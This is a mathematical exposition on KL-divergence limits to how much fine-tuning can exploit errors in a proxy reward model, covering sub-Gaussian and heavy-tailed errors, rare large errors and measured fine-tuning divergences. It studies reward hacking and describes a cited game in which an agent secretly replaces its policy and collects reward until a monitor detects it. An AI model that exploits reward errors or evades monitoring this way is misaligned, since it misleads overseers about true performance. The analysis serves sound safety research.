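Errors at least $3\sigma$ above the average then have probability at most 1.1 percent, and errors at least $5\sigma$ above it have probability at most 3.7 in a million. Gozlan and Léonard derive concentration inequalities by conditioning on events in a similar way, and they credit the argument to Marton.

To recover the sub-Gaussian condition with the same $\sigma$, we need the policies that exploit the most error for their divergence, which reweight the reference probabilities by $\exp(\lambda e)$. For these policies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality is an equality. If such a policy has exploited error $\Delta$ and KL divergence $k$, then $\log m(\lambda) = \lambda\Delta - k$. Assuming the limit, $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2k}$, gives

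$$\log m(\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\sigma\sqrt{2k} - k \;=\; \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2} - \left(\sqrt{k} - \frac{\lambda\sigma}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 \;\le\; \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

If $m(\lambda)$ were infinite, the reweighted policy would not exist. Capping the error at some value $c$ inside the exponent avoids this. The same steps then give the bound for the capped error for every $c$, and letting $c$ tend to infinity gives the bound for the error itself.

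In the letter example, the limit fails if $\sigma$ is set to the error's standard deviation of 0.66, which is too small. The policy that reweights by $\exp(e)$ gives the polished summary a probability of 0.51. Its KL divergence is 0.44 nats and its exploited error is 0.78, which exceeds the limit of 0.62 for $\sigma = 0.66$ but not the limit of 0.94 for $\sigma = 1$.

Therefore, no weaker assumption about the tail can guarantee the limit $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ for every policy at every divergence. A weaker assumption can still give this limit up to some maximum divergence, or a limit that grows faster than the square root of the divergence.

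For a mix of prompts the exact condition is slightly weaker than the one above, because a policy cannot change which prompts arrive. Let $m_x(\lambda)$ be the moment-generating function for prompt $x$, with the error centred on its average for that prompt. Averaging the Donsker–Varadhan inequality over prompts, and noting that it is again an equality for policies that reweight by $\exp(\lambda e)$ on every prompt, shows that the limit holds for all policies exactly when

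$$\mathbb{E}_x \log m_x(\lambda) \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\qquad\text{for every } \lambda > 0.$$

If the error on prompt $x$ has sub-Gaussian parameter $\sigma(x)$, the root mean square of $\sigma(x)$ over prompts can be used as $\sigma$. For instance, if the parameter is 1 on half the prompts and 3 on the other half, $\sigma = 2.24$ is enough.

### Normal errors reach the limit

Suppose that the error has a normal distribution under the reference policy, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting by $\exp(\lambda e)$ keeps the normal shape and the standard deviation, and raises the mean by $s = \lambda\sigma^2$. At an error of $z$, the logarithm of the ratio between the new density and the old one is

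$$\frac{(z-\mu)^2 - (z-\mu-s)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2s(z-\mu) - s^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Under the new distribution, $z - \mu$ has mean $s$, and the KL divergence is $s^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Solving for $s$ gives $s = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, so the average error reaches the limit exactly at every divergence. Raising the average error by one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats, two takes 2 nats, and three takes 4.5 nats.

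Best-of-$n$ comes close to this limit if it selects on the error alone, as it does when all responses have the same true reward. The largest of 16 normal errors is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The KL divergence of best-of-16 is $\log 16 - 15/16 = 1.84$ nats, so the limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Mroueh notes that this limit is tighter than the classical bound for the maximum of $n$ sub-Gaussian variables, $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, which here is 2.35 standard deviations.

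In practice an optimizer selects on the proxy reward, so part of its divergence goes toward raising the true reward. Suppose that the true reward and the error are independent and normal, with standard deviations 2 and 1. The exact solution to the penalized objective raises the mean of each in proportion to its variance. At 2 nats the proxy gain is 4.47, of which 3.58 is true gain and 0.89 is exploited error. The margin is 2, so a developer who knew only the proxy gain, the divergence and $\sigma$ could guarantee a true gain of 2.47. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the proxy gain is still 4.47, but the exploited error is 3.58 and the margin is 4. The guaranteed true gain falls to 0.47, and the actual true gain is 0.89.

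### Tails heavier than Gaussian

The equivalence between tail and limit is not special to the square root. Mroueh quotes a general version from the textbook of Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2013). Let $\psi$ be a convex, continuously differentiable function on the interval from 0 to $b$, with $\psi(0) = \psi'(0) = 0$. Then $\log m(\lambda) \le \psi(\lambda)$ on that interval if and only if every policy with a finite KL divergence satisfies

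$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e \;\le\; \inf_{0<\lambda<b} \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + \psi(\lambda)}{\lambda}.$$

Mroueh uses this result for sub-gamma tails, which allow the moment-generating function to become infinite at some positive $\lambda$. An error is sub-gamma with parameters $\sigma$ and $c$ if

$$\log m(\lambda) \le \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2(1-c\lambda)}\qquad\text{for } 0 < \lambda < \frac{1}{c}.$$

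To find the limit, write $u = 1/\lambda - c$, which is positive on this interval. The quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}\,(u + c) + \sigma^2/(2u)$. The terms $\mathrm{KL}\,u$ and $\sigma^2/(2u)$ again have a fixed product, and their smallest sum is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The remaining term, $c\,\mathrm{KL}$, doesn't depend on $u$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}} + c\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

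The linear term exceeds the square-root term above $2\sigma^2/c^2$ nats. If $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 0.1$, this threshold is 200 nats. At 10 nats, the linear term raises the limit only from 4.47 to 5.47.

An exponential error, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, is sub-gamma with $\sigma = 1$ and $c = 1$. Its standard deviation is also 1, so it can be compared with a normal error of the same spread. The table gives the largest exploited error any policy can reach for each distribution.

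| KL (nats) | Normal error | Exponential error | Sub-gamma limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.51 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 4.47 | 12.61 | 14.47 |
| 50 | 10.00 | 54.01 | 60.00 |

At half a nat, Gaussian and exponential errors allow similar amounts of exploitation, but at 50 nats the exponential error allows more than five times as much. A square-root formula can still bound exploitation of the exponential error up to a fixed divergence. With $\sigma = 2.82$, for example, the bound holds up to 10 nats and fails beyond that. For a heavy-tailed error, no such bound exists at any positive divergence.

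Mroueh suggests that developers could raise the upper bound on reward improvement by finding a reference model whose reward has sub-gamma tails. This makes sense if the reward is the true reward, but a heavier tail that comes from the proxy's error instead raises the upper bound on how much optimization can exploit that error.

### One parameter for many error functions

The results so far concern a single error function, and a developer would have to know its tail to use them. In 1999, Bobkov and Götze proved a theorem that covers a family of functions at once. It applies if the error is smooth, meaning that similar responses have similar errors.

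To state it, fix a prompt and let $d(y,y')$ be a metric, a measure of distance between responses. A function $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz if $|f(y) - f(y')| \le L\,d(y,y')$ for every pair of responses. The Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1(P,Q)$ is the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn $Q$ into $P$. The Bobkov–Götze theorem says that these two conditions on the reference distribution $Q$ are equivalent:

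1. Every 1-Lipschitz function is sub-Gaussian under $Q$ with parameter $\sigma$.
2. Every distribution $P$ satisfies $W_1(P,Q) \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}$.

The proof reduces the $W_1$ inequality to the equivalence for a single function. By Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, $W_1(P,Q)$ is the largest value of $\mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f$ over all 1-Lipschitz functions $f$. The inequality for $W_1$ therefore holds exactly when the square-root limit holds for each of these functions. By the single-function equivalence, this happens exactly when each of them is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$. Gozlan and Léonard's survey uses the notation $\mathbf{T}_1(C)$ for the $W_1$ inequality, with $C = 2\sigma^2$.

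The simplest metric sets the distance to 1 between any two different responses. A function is 1-Lipschitz in this metric if its range width is at most 1, so Hoeffding's lemma gives the first condition with $\sigma = 1/2$. The cost of turning one distribution into another is the amount of probability that has to move, which is the total variation distance. The second condition therefore becomes

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)},$$

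which is Pinsker's inequality. Running the theorem in the other direction turns Pinsker's inequality back into Hoeffding's lemma.

With a finer metric, $\sigma$ depends only on the reference policy and the metric, so a developer could study it without any true rewards. If the unknown error is $L$-Lipschitz, the exploited error is at most $L\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For the standard normal distribution, Gozlan and Léonard present an inequality of Talagrand's showing that the root-mean-square distance moved is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The average distance is at most the root mean square, so every 1-Lipschitz function of a standard normal variable is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$. Shifting the distribution gives equality here too.

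It is hard to find a metric on text in which the error is smooth. One candidate is the Hamming distance, the number of token positions at which two responses differ. But inserting "not" into medical advice, or changing one digit of a sum, can turn a correct response into a wrong one that a reward model scores almost as highly. If one token can change the error by the full width $M$ of its range, then $L$ must be at least $M$. Even if the reference policy chose tokens independently, $\sigma$ would be up to $\sqrt{n}/2$ for responses of $n$ tokens. For 500 tokens, the resulting margin would be 22 times the one from the width alone. At that length, the metric would help only if no single token could change the error by more than about 4.5 percent of the error's range.

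Language models also don't choose tokens independently. Suppose the reference policy gives a fixed refusal half the time and a fixed answer otherwise, and the two differ at all $n$ positions. The number of tokens that differ from the refusal is a 1-Lipschitz function that equals 0 or $n$ with equal probability. So $\sigma$ has to be $n/2$, and the limit is no better than the one for bounded error. Austin proves that any distribution over strings is a mixture of simpler distributions, most of which satisfy a related transport inequality. The number of distributions in the mixture can grow exponentially with a measure of how strongly the tokens depend on one another. But fine-tuning can exploit error by changing the mixture weights, for instance by replacing refusals with answers, and an inequality within each part doesn't limit that.

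Distances between a network's internal representations of two responses have a different problem. If the last layer of a reward model is linear, the model's score is Lipschitz in that layer's input features, but the true reward may not be. Two responses can have nearly identical features even though one contains a false claim that the features do not reflect, and a single such pair is enough to make $L$ very large. Sampling pairs can show that a proposed $L$ is too small but cannot confirm that it holds for every pair. Whether any practical metric on text makes reward errors smooth remains an open question.

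### From selection bias to fine-tuning

The square-root limit was in use in data analysis before researchers applied it to language models. Suppose an analyst computes $n$ estimates from a dataset $S$ and reports the one that looks most interesting. Each estimate has noise $X_i$ with mean zero, but the choice $W$ depends on the data, so the noise in the reported estimate can have a positive average. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, recount, Russo and Zou showed that for independent sub-Gaussian noise this selection bias satisfies

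$$\mathbb{E}[X_W] \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,I(W;S)}.$$

Here $I(W;S)$ is the mutual information between the choice and the data, which is the KL divergence from a distribution in which they are independent to their actual joint distribution. The proof is the same as for fine-tuning, with the independent distribution as the reference policy, the actual one as the optimized policy, and the noise as the error. An analyst who always reports the largest of 20 estimates has a mutual information of at most $\log 20$, so the bias is at most $2.45\sigma$. For normal noise, the actual bias is $1.87\sigma$. The sub-Gaussian assumption matters here too. Zhang and colleagues construct a selection rule for heavy-tailed noise whose bias grows without limit while the mutual information stays bounded.

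Xu and Raginsky (2017) applied the argument to learning algorithms. The selected object is the trained model $W$, and the bias is the gap between its average loss on new data and its average loss on the training data $S$. Averaging $n$ independent losses reduces the sub-Gaussian parameter from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the gap is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\,I(W;S)/n}$, where $I(W;S)$ is the mutual information between the model and the training data. With 1,000 training examples, losses between 0 and 1, and 10 nats of mutual information, the bound is about 0.07.

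Mroueh applied the inequality to alignment in 2024 to explain why the reward in earlier experiments grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh and Apoorva Nitsure published a later version at ICLR 2026, which uses the same condition on the reward's tails.

Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, use the same limit on the reward to choose the KL penalty. They study a game in which an agent secretly replaces the reference policy with a fine-tuned one and collects reward until a monitor detects the change from the outputs. Detection time is inversely proportional to the KL divergence, so the agent does best by maximizing the average reward per nat. The best policy solves the usual penalized objective, with $\beta$ equal to that maximum. The game assumes that the reference policy has a negative average reward, say $-a$. By the square-root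 limit, a policy at $K$ nats has an average reward of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K} - a$. Dividing by $K$ and maximizing gives

$$\beta \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2a},$$

with the maximum at $K = 2a^2/\sigma^2$. For $\sigma = 1$ and $a = 0.1$, the best $\beta$ is at most 5. Harris and colleagues use this value as the upper end of a search that halves the remaining interval after each fine-tuning run.

Their stated assumption, that the reward is sub-Gaussian with the same $\sigma$ under every policy, is stronger than their derivation needs. It forces the reward for each prompt to be bounded. If a policy gives two responses with equal probability, the standard deviation of the reward is half the difference between the two scores. This standard deviation can't exceed $\sigma$, so the scores of any two responses to a prompt differ by at most $2\sigma$. The derivation uses only the tail under the reference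 policy, which allows the reward to be unbounded.

### Reward tails and error tails

Mroueh, and separately Harris and colleagues, limit the proxy gain by assuming that the reward has sub-Gaussian tails. The limit on exploited error requires the error to have sub-Gaussian tails, and neither assumption implies the other. Suppose a proxy scores responses between 0 and 1 and agrees with the true reward except on a few harmful responses, whose true reward is $-1000$. The proxy reward is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1/2$, but some errors are at least 1,000. Now suppose the true reward is a profit with very heavy tails, and the proxy estimates it to within a dollar. The exploited error then has a square-root limit with $\sigma = 1$, but the proxy gain has no such limit.

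If the proxy reward and the true reward are both sub-Gaussian, with parameters $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_*$, then the error is sub-Gaussian with parameter at most $\sigma_r + \sigma_*$. The limit on exploited error only requires the condition to hold, at every relevant $\lambda$, for the upper tail of the proxy reward and the lower tail of the true reward, since the error is large when the proxy is high or the true reward is low. Developers can study the distribution of proxy scores by sampling responses, but Mroueh acknowledges that they lack the same information about the true reward.

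Mroueh's own results on the true reward point in the opposite direction from the margin, since they bound the true gain from above. For the exact solution to the penalized objective, one of them is equivalent to a lower bound on the exploited error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e \;\ge\; \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_*}\exp\!\left(\frac{e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}e}{\beta}\right).$$

Here $\pi_*$ is the policy that the same penalty would produce with the true reward in place of the proxy. In the letter example with $\beta = 1.44$, the right-hand side is 0.26. The exploited error of 0.55 therefore lies between a lower bound of 0.26 and the margin of 0.81, and the true gain of 0.375 lies between 0.11 and 0.66. The lower bound explains why optimization can hurt, but developers cannot use it during training because computing it requires the true reward.

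Mroueh also applies the square-root limit with the two policies exchanged, which gives a margin of $\sigma_\pi\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)}$ for the error, where $\sigma_\pi$ is a sub-Gaussian parameter of the error under the optimized policy. In the letter example, the reversed divergence is 0.31 nats and $\sigma_\pi = 1$ is valid, so the margin is 0.79 instead of 0.81. Exploited responses are common under the optimized policy, so reviewers are more likely to find them in a modest sample from it. But the reversed divergence is infinite if the optimized policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference policy can produce. In the letter example, it grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero, while the usual divergence never exceeds 2.08 nats.

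## Rare large errors and the correct value of sigma

In the letter example, the smallest valid $\sigma$ is 0.88, compared with a standard deviation of 0.66. The gap is much wider when an error is usually zero and very rarely large, and a margin computed from the standard deviation can then be more than a hundred times too small.

### The smallest valid sigma for a two-valued error

The sub-Gaussian condition requires $\sigma^2$ to be at least

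$$h(\lambda) = \frac{2\log m(\lambda)}{\lambda^2}$$

for every $\lambda$, so the smallest valid $\sigma^2$ is the largest value of $h$. Marchal and Arbel (2017), in *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions*, call it the optimal proxy variance. (The "proxy" here is a stand-in for the variance and has nothing to do with proxy rewards.) As $\lambda$ goes to zero, $h(\lambda)$ tends to the ordinary variance. The standard deviation is therefore a valid $\sigma$ only if $h$ is never larger than it is at zero.

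Suppose that the error equals $M$ with probability $p$ under the reference policy and 0 otherwise, with $p$ below one half. Its variance is $M^2p(1-p)$, but its smallest valid $\sigma^2$ is

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{M^2(1-2p)}{2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

Kearns and Saul derived the formula in *Large Deviation Methods for Approximate Probabilistic Inference* (1998) to bound probabilities in large networks of binary variables. They found the maximum of $h$ by setting its derivative to zero. In *The sub-Gaussian norm of a binary random variable* (2013), Buldygin and Moskvichova also determined the exact constant. Schlemm (2014), in *The Kearns-Saul inequality for Bernoulli and Poisson-binomial distributions*, proved that $h$ rises to a single peak and then falls, which an earlier paper had left open.

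Schlemm's argument is short. Take $M = 1$ and write $\psi = \log m$ and $L = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. Let $\tau$ be the error's probability after reweighting by $\exp(\lambda e)$, so that $\psi'(\lambda) = \tau - p$ and $\psi''(\lambda) = \tau(1-\tau)$. Then

$$h'(\lambda) = \frac{2F(\lambda)}{\lambda^3}, \qquad F(\lambda) = \lambda\psi'(\lambda) - 2\psi(\lambda), \qquad F''(\lambda) = \lambda\,\tau(1-\tau)(1-2\tau).$$

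Both $F$ and its first derivative are zero at $\lambda = 0$. As $\lambda$ grows from zero, $\tau$ stays below one half until $\lambda = L$, so $F$ is convex and positive up to that point. Beyond $L$, $F$ is concave and returns to zero only once, at $\lambda = 2L$, where $\tau = 1-p$ and $\psi = (1-2p)L$. For negative $\lambda$, $F$ is concave and therefore negative, and dividing by the negative $\lambda^3$ makes $h'$ positive. So $h$ increases up to $\lambda = 2L$ and decreases afterwards, and its maximum is $(1-2p)/(2L)$.

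For a two-valued error, the standard deviation is the smallest valid $\sigma$ only when $p = 1/2$. *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen, 2019) gives two conditions that any bounded error must meet for its standard deviation to be the smallest valid $\sigma$. Its distribution must have no skew, and its fourth central moment must be at most three times the squared variance. An error spread uniformly over its range meets both conditions, with $\sigma = 0.29M$. An error that is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and otherwise 0, is symmetric but violates the second condition whenever the nonzero values have a total probability below one third.

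The formula also gives a valid $\sigma$ for errors that take more than two values, by the two-value argument for Hoeffding's lemma, if $p$ is the position of the average error within its range. This $\sigma$ is below $M/2$ even when the average lies in the lower half of the range. In the letter example, $M = 2$ and the average error is one eighth of the way up the range, so $\sigma = 0.88$. At 0.33 nats, this lowers the margin from 0.81 to 0.71 and raises the guaranteed true gain from 0.11 to 0.21.

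### An error with a probability of one in a million

Suppose a reward model overrates one response in a million by $M$ and scores all the others correctly. The standard deviation of the error is $0.001M$, but the smallest valid $\sigma$ is $0.19M$, 190 times larger.

Now suppose that training raises the probability of the overrated responses to one half. The cheapest way to do this keeps the relative probabilities the same among the overrated responses, and the same among the rest. Its KL divergence is

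$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}} = 6.56 - 0.35 = 6.21 \text{ nats}.$$

The average error has risen by $0.5M$. If $\sigma$ is set to the standard deviation, the margin is $0.0035M$, about 140 times too small. With the correct $\sigma$, the margin is $0.67M$. The following table compares three margins with the largest exploited error any policy can reach, all in units of $M$.

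| KL (nats) | Error probability reached | Largest exploited error | Margin from standard deviation | Margin from correct $\sigma$ | Margin from $M/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.012 | 0.0004 | 0.085 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.095 | 0.0014 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 6.21 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.0035 | 0.67 | 1.76 |
| 13.8 | 99.9999% | 1.00 | 0.0053 | 1.00 | 2.63 |

A single nat is enough to turn a one-in-a-million error into one that appears in almost a tenth of responses.

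The correct margin in the last row equals the exploited error exactly, and the same happens for every $p$ below one half. Raising the error's probability from $p$ to $1-p$ takes

$$(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p} + p\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (1-2p)\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

nats. Multiplying twice this divergence by $\sigma^2$ cancels the logarithms and leaves $M^2(1-2p)^2$, so the margin is $M(1-2p)$. The average error also rises by $M(1-2p)$. No smaller $\sigma$ can therefore be valid at every divergence. At lower divergences, the correct $\sigma$ leaves some slack, and the two-outcome bound in the proof for bounded error gives the exact value if $p$ is known.

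A cap on the divergence limits the values of $\lambda$ that matter, so it can permit a smaller $\sigma$. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) solves the two-valued case with this restriction on $\lambda$. The restriction doesn't change $\sigma$ if the permitted values include the peak of $h$, which is at $\lambda = 27.6/M$ for the one-in-a-million error. With a cap of 1 nat, the condition has to hold only up to $\lambda = 14.4/M$, and $\sigma = 0.099M$ is enough. This reduces the margin at 1 nat from $0.27M$ to $0.14M$, which is still about a hundred times the margin computed with the standard deviation as $\sigma$.

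### The cost of making a rare error certain

Let $A$ be a set of responses that the reference policy gives with total probability $p$. If a policy always gives a response from $A$, grouping outcomes by whether they belong to $A$ shows that its KL divergence is at least

$$\mathrm{kl}(1,p) = 1\cdot\ln\frac{1}{p} + 0 = \ln\frac{1}{p}.$$

The resampling policy from the proof of the converse reaches this minimum. Making the large errors ten times rarer raises the minimum by only 2.3 nats. The table shows the resulting standard deviation and $\sigma$, again in units of $M$.

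| $p$ | Standard deviation | Smallest valid $\sigma$ | Nats to reach one half | Nats to reach certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.099 | 0.33 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.27 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 0.001 | 0.19 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.00003 | 0.16 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

For small $p$, the standard deviation shrinks like $M\sqrt{p}$, while $\sigma$ shrinks like $M/\sqrt{2\ln(1/p)}$. Halving the $\sigma$ of a one-in-a-million error without making the error smaller would require reducing its probability to about one in $10^{24}$.

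Because $\sigma$ is proportional to the size of the error and barely depends on its probability, reducing the variance can make exploitation worse. Suppose a reward model overrates one response in a million by 1 point, and its replacement overrates one in a billion by 10 points. The standard deviation of the error falls from 0.001 to 0.0003, but the smallest valid $\sigma$ rises from 0.19 to 1.55.

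The relevant probability is the total probability of all the overrated responses. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so making it common takes a large divergence. Kwa and colleagues used automated search to find a high-scoring token sequence whose log-probability under Llama 2-chat was about $-1340$. Giving that response 1 percent of the time takes 13.35 nats of divergence and raises the average reward by only about 0.02. With slightly more divergence, 13.8 nats, a policy could always respond from a class with a total probability of one in a million. An error shared by many different responses, such as a bonus for any answer that cites an invented source, therefore takes much less divergence to exploit than an error on one exact string.

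### Estimating sigma from samples

A developer might estimate $\sigma$ by drawing responses from the reference policy, having experts determine their true reward, and computing the errors. With 10,000 responses, the chance of missing a one-in-a-million error is 99 percent. If the sample misses it, every observed error is zero, so the estimated $\sigma$ is zero whether the developer uses the standard deviation or the largest value of $h$.

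If the sample contains one overrated response, the estimate of $p$ is $1/10{,}000$. The estimated standard deviation is then $0.01M$, which is still much too small to serve as $\sigma$, but the Kearns–Saul formula gives $0.23M$, not far above the correct $0.19M$. A rough estimate of the error's frequency is therefore good enough for the Kearns–Saul formula. The difficulty is finding the error at all, since an error with probability $1/n$ is missing from 37 percent of samples of $n$ responses.

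In practice the sample would also contain many small errors, which make the estimate look more informative than it is. Suppose every response has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $0.05M$, and independently one response in a million is overrated by a further $M$. The rare error contributes 0.04 percent of the variance. For independent errors the logarithms of the moment-generating functions add up, and $h$ is constant for the normal part, so the smallest valid $\sigma^2$ is

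$$0.0025M^2 + 0.0362M^2 = 0.0387M^2.$$

This gives $\sigma = 0.197M$, and the rare error accounts for 94 percent of $\sigma^2$. A sample without the rare error would give an estimate of $\sigma = 0.05M$. From about half a nat of KL divergence onward, a policy can exceed the margin based on that estimate by exploiting the rare error alone. At 6.21 nats the margin is $0.18M$, but a policy can exploit $0.5M$ of error.

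The number of samples needed grows exponentially with the divergence. A policy at $K$ nats can produce with certainty any error whose probability in ordinary samples is at least $e^{-K}$, and seeing an error at that threshold takes on the order of $e^K$ ordinary draws. That is about 22,000 draws for 10 nats and 485 million for 20 nats. Rarer errors can matter too, since the policy can still make them fairly common.

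The optimizer also learns from samples, so with best-of-$n$ it is about as unlikely to encounter the error. Best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats, and at that divergence the correct margin for the one-in-a-million error is $0.36M$. But the error appears among 16 draws with a probability of at most 16 in a million, so the expected error under best-of-16 is at most $0.000016M$.

Reinforcement learning changes the distribution it samples from, which weakens the objection. Suppose a response is overrated only if it has two independent features, say a confident tone and an invented citation, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the proxy reward also slightly favours each feature by itself, training can make both more common before any response has combined them. Raising one feature's probability to one half takes 2.8 nats of KL divergence. Doing so for both takes 5.5 nats, and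 a quarter of all responses then have the large error. The limit covers such policies because it does not depend on how the optimizer found them.

### The price of using half the range

Hoeffding's $M/2$ avoids the estimation problem because it is a valid $\sigma$ however rare the errors are, provided that $M$ covers them all. But it makes the margin 2.6 times larger than necessary for the one-in-a-million error. Above 2 nats the margin exceeds $M$, so it is weaker than the limit already set by the error's range. With the correct $\sigma$, this happens only above 13.8 nats.

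Knowing only the reference policy doesn't usually help the developer get a smaller $\sigma$. Marchal and Arbel describe Ordentlich and Weinberger's refinement of Pinsker's inequality, which covers all errors of width $M$ at once. It uses the same formula, with $p$ replaced by the balance coefficient, which is the largest value of $\min(Q(A), 1-Q(A))$ over all events $A$. If the policy gives one response 99.9 percent of the time, the coefficient is at most 0.001 and $\sigma$ is at most $0.27M$. But if a language model spreads its probability over many individually rare responses, some event has probability close to one half. The refinement then gives almost exactly $M/2$, and the developer has to know something about the error itself to do better.

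An upper bound on the average error is enough to choose $\sigma$, because the Kearns–Saul formula increases with $p$ up to one half. Suppose the error lies between 0 and $M$, and experts find no error in $N$ independent responses from the reference policy. With 95 percent confidence, the probability of any error is then at most about $3/N$, and the average error is at most $3M/N$. With $N = 10{,}000$, this justifies $\sigma = 0.25M$, half of Hoeffding's value. Increasing $N$ to a million lowers it only to $0.20M$. Unlike an estimate from the sample's standard deviation, this $\sigma$ allows for errors that the sample could have missed, but it requires a known $M$ and experts who can recognize errors.

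If the proxy sometimes underrates responses, the range extends below zero and the average error can sit near the middle, where the formula gives $M/2$ again. Treating overrating and underrating separately avoids this. Write $e = e^+ - e^-$, where $e^+$ is the amount by which the proxy overrates a response and $e^-$ the amount by which it underrates it. Training can at most remove all the underrating, so

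$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi} e - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e \;\le\; \sigma_+\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)} + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0} e^-,$$

where $\sigma_+$ is a sub-Gaussian parameter for $e^+$ alone. Take a test suite that wrongly passes one program in 1,000 and wrongly fails another one in 1,000. Its errors run from $-1$ to $1$, so Hoeffding's lemma gives $\sigma = 1$ and a margin of 1 at half a nat. The separate bound gives $0.269 + 0.001 = 0.27$.

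## Measured fine-tuning divergences and the margins they give

For a given $\sigma$, the margin depends only on the KL divergence. A policy at 100 nats has a margin about 70 times as large as one at 0.02 nats. But papers often report the divergence per token, in the opposite direction, or from a different reference policy, and those figures can't be used directly in the formula.

### Divergences that optimized policies reach

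The clearest figures come from best-of-$n$, because its divergence can be calculated from $n$. Gao and colleagues first selected among up to 1,000 responses, a divergence of about 6 nats, and fitted a formula for the gold score. They then tested the formula on up to 60,000 responses, or about 10 nats. They calculated both divergences with an expression from Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 work on summarization. Both are per whole response and measure the optimized policy's divergence from the initial one, as the limit requires.

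Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so the margin grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Reinforcement learning also diverged far more from the initial policy than best-of-$n$ did for the same proxy gain. Gao and colleagues suggest that this is because best-of-$n$ searches close to the initial policy, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the previous step ended.

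Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, built a network whose total divergence over a 256-token conversation cannot exceed a preset limit, and trained agents with limits of 10 and 20 nats. They had first tried a constant penalty per token, but once an agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

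A policy trained without a KL penalty does not necessarily move far from the original model. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. Among the policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on the model's own responses tended towards those closest in KL to the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could end up arbitrarily far away. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also measured smaller divergences for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, than for supervised fine-tuning. However, a divergence smaller than that of supervised fine-tuning can still be well above 2 nats.

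For agents that act over many turns, *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) found that adding or removing the KL penalty did not noticeably change success rates during training. Success rates give only a lower bound on the divergence. In the same paper, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded in 13.3 percent of test runs after supervised fine-tuning and in 24.4 percent after further training with GRPO. Grouping runs by success or failure shows that the KL divergence of the second policy from the first is at least $\mathrm{kl}(0.244, 0.133) = 0.044$ nats per run. The actual divergence may be far larger, because training also changes wording and tactics that have no effect on success.

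If a policy trained with a KL penalty does at least as well as the reference policy on the penalized objective, then $\beta$ times its divergence from the reference is at most its proxy gain. For a reward between 0 and 1, the divergence is then at most $1/\beta$. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trains on a set of grade-school mathematics problems with a coefficient of 0.001. If that penalty applies to the whole-response divergence from the reference policy, it guarantees only a divergence of at most 1,000 nats. Guaranteeing at most 2 nats would take a coefficient of 0.5.

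### Converting reported figures to nats per response

The most common difference is the unit. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token amounts to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens and 100 nats over 10,000. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), a model for catalytic materials, uses a penalty that averages the log-ratios of a response's tokens. The paper calls this equivalent to a one-sample estimate of the divergence on the whole sequence, but the two differ by a factor equal to the number of tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) instead sums the log-probabilities over the response, which gives the unit the limit requires.

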